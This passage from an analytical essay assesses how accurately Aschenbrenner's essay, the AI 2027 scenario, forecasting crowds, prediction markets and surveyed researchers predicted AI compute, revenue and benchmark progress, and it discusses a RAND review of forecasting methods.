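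| Practical speed-up | Low so far (time horizon) | | | | Open | High for 2025, low by late 2026 | Open (Lunt) |
| Risk levels | | | | Low on biological and similar threats (30%) | | About right, no number | High on misinformation (Marcus) |
| Public concern | | | | High by a factor of 3 | | High | |

Almost half of the cells are empty, and even in the fuller rows the forecasts are seldom directly comparable. In the mathematics row, tournament participants forecast up to three years ahead, the Metaculus crowd and the volunteers about one year, and the surveyed researchers ten years.

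On computing power, Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters expected too much of chips, but they expected far too little of the largest training run. On Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the median was 17,000 and the result was 321,000. (A petaFLOPS-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the result is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.) The median was too low by 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about two and a half years of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate. However, most forecasters had probably answered before an earlier deadline on the same question was settled at 31,700, because the median is lower than that.

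The entry for *AI 2027* on risk also needs a qualification. *AI 2027* predicted that AI systems in normal use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Its authors list this as a possible counterexample to the *AI 2027* prediction, but the prediction covered only behaviour that users hadn't prompted, and the Grok incident involved both prompted and unprompted behaviour.

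### What the crowds expected when the narratives appeared

A fair comparison with Aschenbrenner needs crowd forecasts from around June 2024, and one with *AI 2027* needs forecasts from around April 2025, but few exist. Metaculus opened seven questions inspired by Aschenbrenner's essay on 31 August 2024, almost three months after it came out. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus series on the scenario ten weeks after the scenario was published. People who answered these questions had more recent news than the writers did and had probably read the essay or scenario, so agreement between their forecasts and the published ones isn't independent support for either.

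The best match is on OpenAI's revenue. Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI would reach $10 billion a year by "late 2024/early 2025" if the trend held. A Manifold user turned this into a market, *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?* The market's early prices probably date from the second half of 2024, and the later ones are from April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared.

| OpenAI passes $10 billion by the end of | Early price | April 2025 price |
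|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 26% | 9% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 55% | 43% |
| September 2025 | 60% | 65% |
| December 2025 | 61% | 71% |

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 and about $20 billion a year later. If it grew steadily in between, it passed $10 billion after

$$12\times\frac{\ln(10/5.5)}{\ln(20/5.5)}\approx 5.6\text{ months},$$

or around the middle of June 2025. The early prices reach 50% in early June, so the traders were almost exactly right, and Aschenbrenner's wording was between three and eight months too early. His trend line itself, which reaches $10 billion in April, was only about two months early.

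The traders' success shouldn't count for much, because there were only 13 of them and they were using play money. Some of their reasoning was also poor. In the comments on Manifold, one trader expected revenue to double each year and not to pass $10 billion until the first half of 2026, and another objected that demand was finite.

By April 2025 the market's forecasts had become worse. It still gave a 9% chance that OpenAI had passed $10 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2024, months after that date, so nobody was correcting the prices. It also implied a 29% chance that OpenAI wouldn't pass that level at any time in 2025. Yet one commenter had quoted OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025, which would require an annualised rate above $10 billion at some point in the year. In the same month *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for the end of the year, which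 was much closer to the actual figure.

Crowds stayed cautious about larger sums. In 2025 the Metaculus crowd presumably put the chance of a single AI developer making $100 billion in 2027 at close to 45%, because forecasters on *Will the community prediction be higher than 45.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) thought the crowd's forecast was about as likely to be above 45% as below it a week later. By June 2026 the forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) was 82.5%, but with only two forecasters shown. Anthropic alone was taking in about $67 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so 45% now looks low. The question resolves in January 2028.

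Traders on Manifold were readier to accept Aschenbrenner's forecasts of hardware than of abilities. In April 2025 they gave an 82% chance on *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, but only a 31% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's work before 2027. Aschenbrenner's deadline is a year later, at the end of 2027, so traders doubted his actual claim less than the 31% suggests. Researchers' forecasts were even further from his. In December 2024, their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042.

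Aschenbrenner's forecast of hardware growth has done well so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and projects 1.4 million for xAI's Colossus 2 in 2026. Aschenbrenner had forecast about one million, though for a single training cluster rather than a data centre.

In October 2025, six months after *AI 2027* was published, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 57% chance to a public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of the year. That was high with three months to go, because the largest known model at the time, Grok 4, had used about half as much, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The *AI 2027* team later estimated that no leading company had gone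 much beyond GPT-4.5, so the scenario and the traders probably both overestimated how fast training runs would grow. The traders did better on politics. They gave only a 13% chance to the Chinese government nationalising AI research, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026 and hadn't happened by August.

### SWE-bench Verified: two forecasts with one mistake

The AI Digest volunteers were 7 points too high (88% against an actual 80.9%) and *AI 2027* was 10.5 points too high (85% against 74.5%), so the volunteers seem to have done better.

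Points are a poor scale here, because the last problems on a benchmark are usually the hardest. The share of problems left unsolved is fairer. The volunteers expected 12% and the result was 19.1%, while the authors expected 15% and the result was 25.5%:

$$\frac{12}{19.1}\approx0.63\qquad\qquad\frac{15}{25.5}\approx0.59$$

The authors and the volunteers both expected about three-fifths as many unsolved problems as there were. The authors' error is a little harder to excuse because they were forecasting only a few months ahead and the volunteers about a year, but the difference between the two groups is small.

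Both errors also come from starting with OpenAI's inflated figure of about 72% for o3 instead of the true record of 62%. If the authors had added their expected gain of 13 points to 62%, they would have forecast 75%, almost exactly the result, though the true record may have risen a little by April, when they published. The same correction would make the volunteers' forecast slightly low. So neither forecast is good evidence that people overestimated how fast coding scores would rise.

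Epoch AI notes that some volunteers started from 55%, the score of an Amazon coding agent, rather than 72%, because the organisers updated their reference figures several weeks into the survey. This must have lowered the median, which was still too high. Epoch AI also found that all the models it had ever tested on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them together to score 88%.

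These two cases of excessive optimism rest on the same footnote about o3, so they count as one. The two groups also overlapped, since Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and handled the survey's rulings. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

### Revenue: three companies against one

The volunteers' revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the one in *AI 2027* was too low by a factor of 1.1. But the volunteers forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while *AI 2027* forecast only OpenAI's.

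At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about $5.5 billion of the $6.4 billion total, or 86%. If the volunteers expected that share to stay the same, their $16 billion forecast included about $13.8 billion for OpenAI and about $2 billion for the other two companies. OpenAI reached about $20 billion, so their forecast for it was too low by a factor of about 1.5. The other two companies reached about $10 billion. In proportional terms, half of the gap between the volunteers and the authors comes from companies that the authors left out of their number.

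The authors also published three or four months later, when OpenAI was already larger. Annual growth rates remove this advantage. The volunteers' median amounts to growth of about 2.5 times a year. If OpenAI's revenue rose steadily through 2025, it was about $7.6 billion at the start of April, and the authors' $18 billion amounts to growth of about 3.2 times a year. Aschenbrenner's trend, which doubles every six months, can go on the same scale:

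| Forecast | Date | Growth expected, per year | OpenAI's actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's trend | June 2024 | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| AI Digest volunteers | Around December 2024 | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | About 3.2 times | 3.6 times |

The forecasts from Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* were about equally close to the result, on opposite sides of it, and the volunteers' forecasts were clearly further away. Aschenbrenner was forecasting furthest ahead.

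The comparison slightly favors him because it uses the better of his two revenue forecasts. If it used only the other one, $100 billion for one big technology company, he would rank behind *AI 2027*.

Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue results fit poorly with the second half of this view, because even the volunteers, who were optimistic, underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

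### How much of the ranking is left

Someone who reads the large table column by column would probably rank the two narratives first, then the volunteers and Metaculus, then the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and the surveyed researchers. Much of that order depends on when people answered. The announcement of o3 alone moved the volunteers' median for FrontierMath by about 40 points within a few weeks, more than most of the differences between groups in the table.

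The tournament's participants finished in October 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their errors aren't comparable with those of people who answered in 2024 or 2025. For the same reason, Metaculus's nineteenfold error on training computation is weak evidence that its crowd was worse than Aschenbrenner, who wrote over a year after GPT-4's release. But experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered the same questions in the same months, so timing doesn't explain the experts' advantage on AI.

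The narrative forecasters also chose what to forecast. Almost half of *AI 2027*'s graded predictions were about computing power, and it did well on those. Its record was much more ordinary on the measures in the table that the volunteers also forecast, where it was too high on coding and public concern and close on revenue.

Kokotajlo ranked high among the early respondents to the AI Digest survey, which is the only direct test of whether someone who writes narrative forecasts can also forecast questions written by other people. His rank suggests real skill, but the questions suited him, since his own organisation had worked on the survey and Epoch AI describes the topics as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". A sceptic might have asked about productivity statistics or the share of jobs lost, and Marcus would probably have beaten Kokotajlo on some of those questions.

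The number of rows exaggerates the amount of evidence. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability. If $n$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), that is 1.3. A forecaster who guessed correctly that reasoning models would work gets credit five times for what was mostly one good guess. The whole period may contain only four or so large surprises: the exam scores of 2022 and 2023, reasoning models, the revenue of 2025, and the speed-up that METR reported in late 2026. Four surprises can't put seven sources in order.

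Most of the narrative forecasts came without probabilities. *AI 2027* gave a figure of $18 billion, which could have meant a likely range of $15 billion to $22 billion or one of $5 billion to $60 billion. The narrower range would deserve more credit for a result of $20 billion, but readers can't tell which was meant. Volunteers who gave ranges could be shown wrong when results fell outside them, as happened to many on revenue.

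Averaging, by contrast, favours the groups. The table shows medians of many people's forecasts for the volunteers, the tournament groups and the Metaculus crowd, but individual forecasts for Aschenbrenner and Marcus. Medians were much more accurate than individuals in the 2022 tournament, so someone who does as well as a crowd's median has probably done better than most of its members. But readers remember these two essays out of hundreds, and some of the forgotten ones were probably wrong in ways that nobody has checked.

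Two of the comparisons are reasonably well supported. The tournament's experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks than its superforecasters, and both narratives made more accurate assumptions about OpenAI's growth than the volunteers did. Neither the narratives nor the markets were clearly more accurate, because Manifold's traders did slightly better than Aschenbrenner on the date of OpenAI's first $10 billion but much worse than *AI 2027* on its revenue for 2025.

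### Tracking accuracy by type of forecaster

In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could then use those records to weight longer-range forecasts. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set a precedent by sponsoring a tournament between 2011 and 2015 whose records showed which people and methods did far better than the baselines.

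The review has little evidence on which type of forecaster predicts AI progress best. It relies on Steinhardt's two rounds and concludes that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept guessing too low. Those researchers are mainly Steinhardt himself, who published no forecasts of his own in the first round. The review also calls Hypermind's forecasters superforecasters, although Steinhardt ranked the two groups separately. If organisers had weighted forecasts on this basis, they would have favoured machine learning researchers in general because one professor did well in one year.

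Weights would be hard to use even with better records because, as the review acknowledges, nobody has worked out how to apply them to distant questions. The review cites a study of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. Results from the 2022 tournament showed no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

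The review also rates the robustness of signals that decision-makers might follow. It rates trends in computing power and capital investment "high", and forecasts of economic impact and of specific AGI dates "low". The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate. Despite the high rating for computing power trends, forecasts of computing power varied widely in accuracy. Aschenbrenner extended the trend and came within a factor of 1.4, while the Metaculus crowd was wrong by a factor of 19.

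One of the recommendations, to standardise the wording of questions and the rules for deciding them, would be easy to adopt. The review cites research showing that independent tests often give much lower scores than developers report, as happened with o3 on FrontierMath. If organisers stated whose tests count and how many attempts a model gets, every type of forecaster would be predicting the same result.
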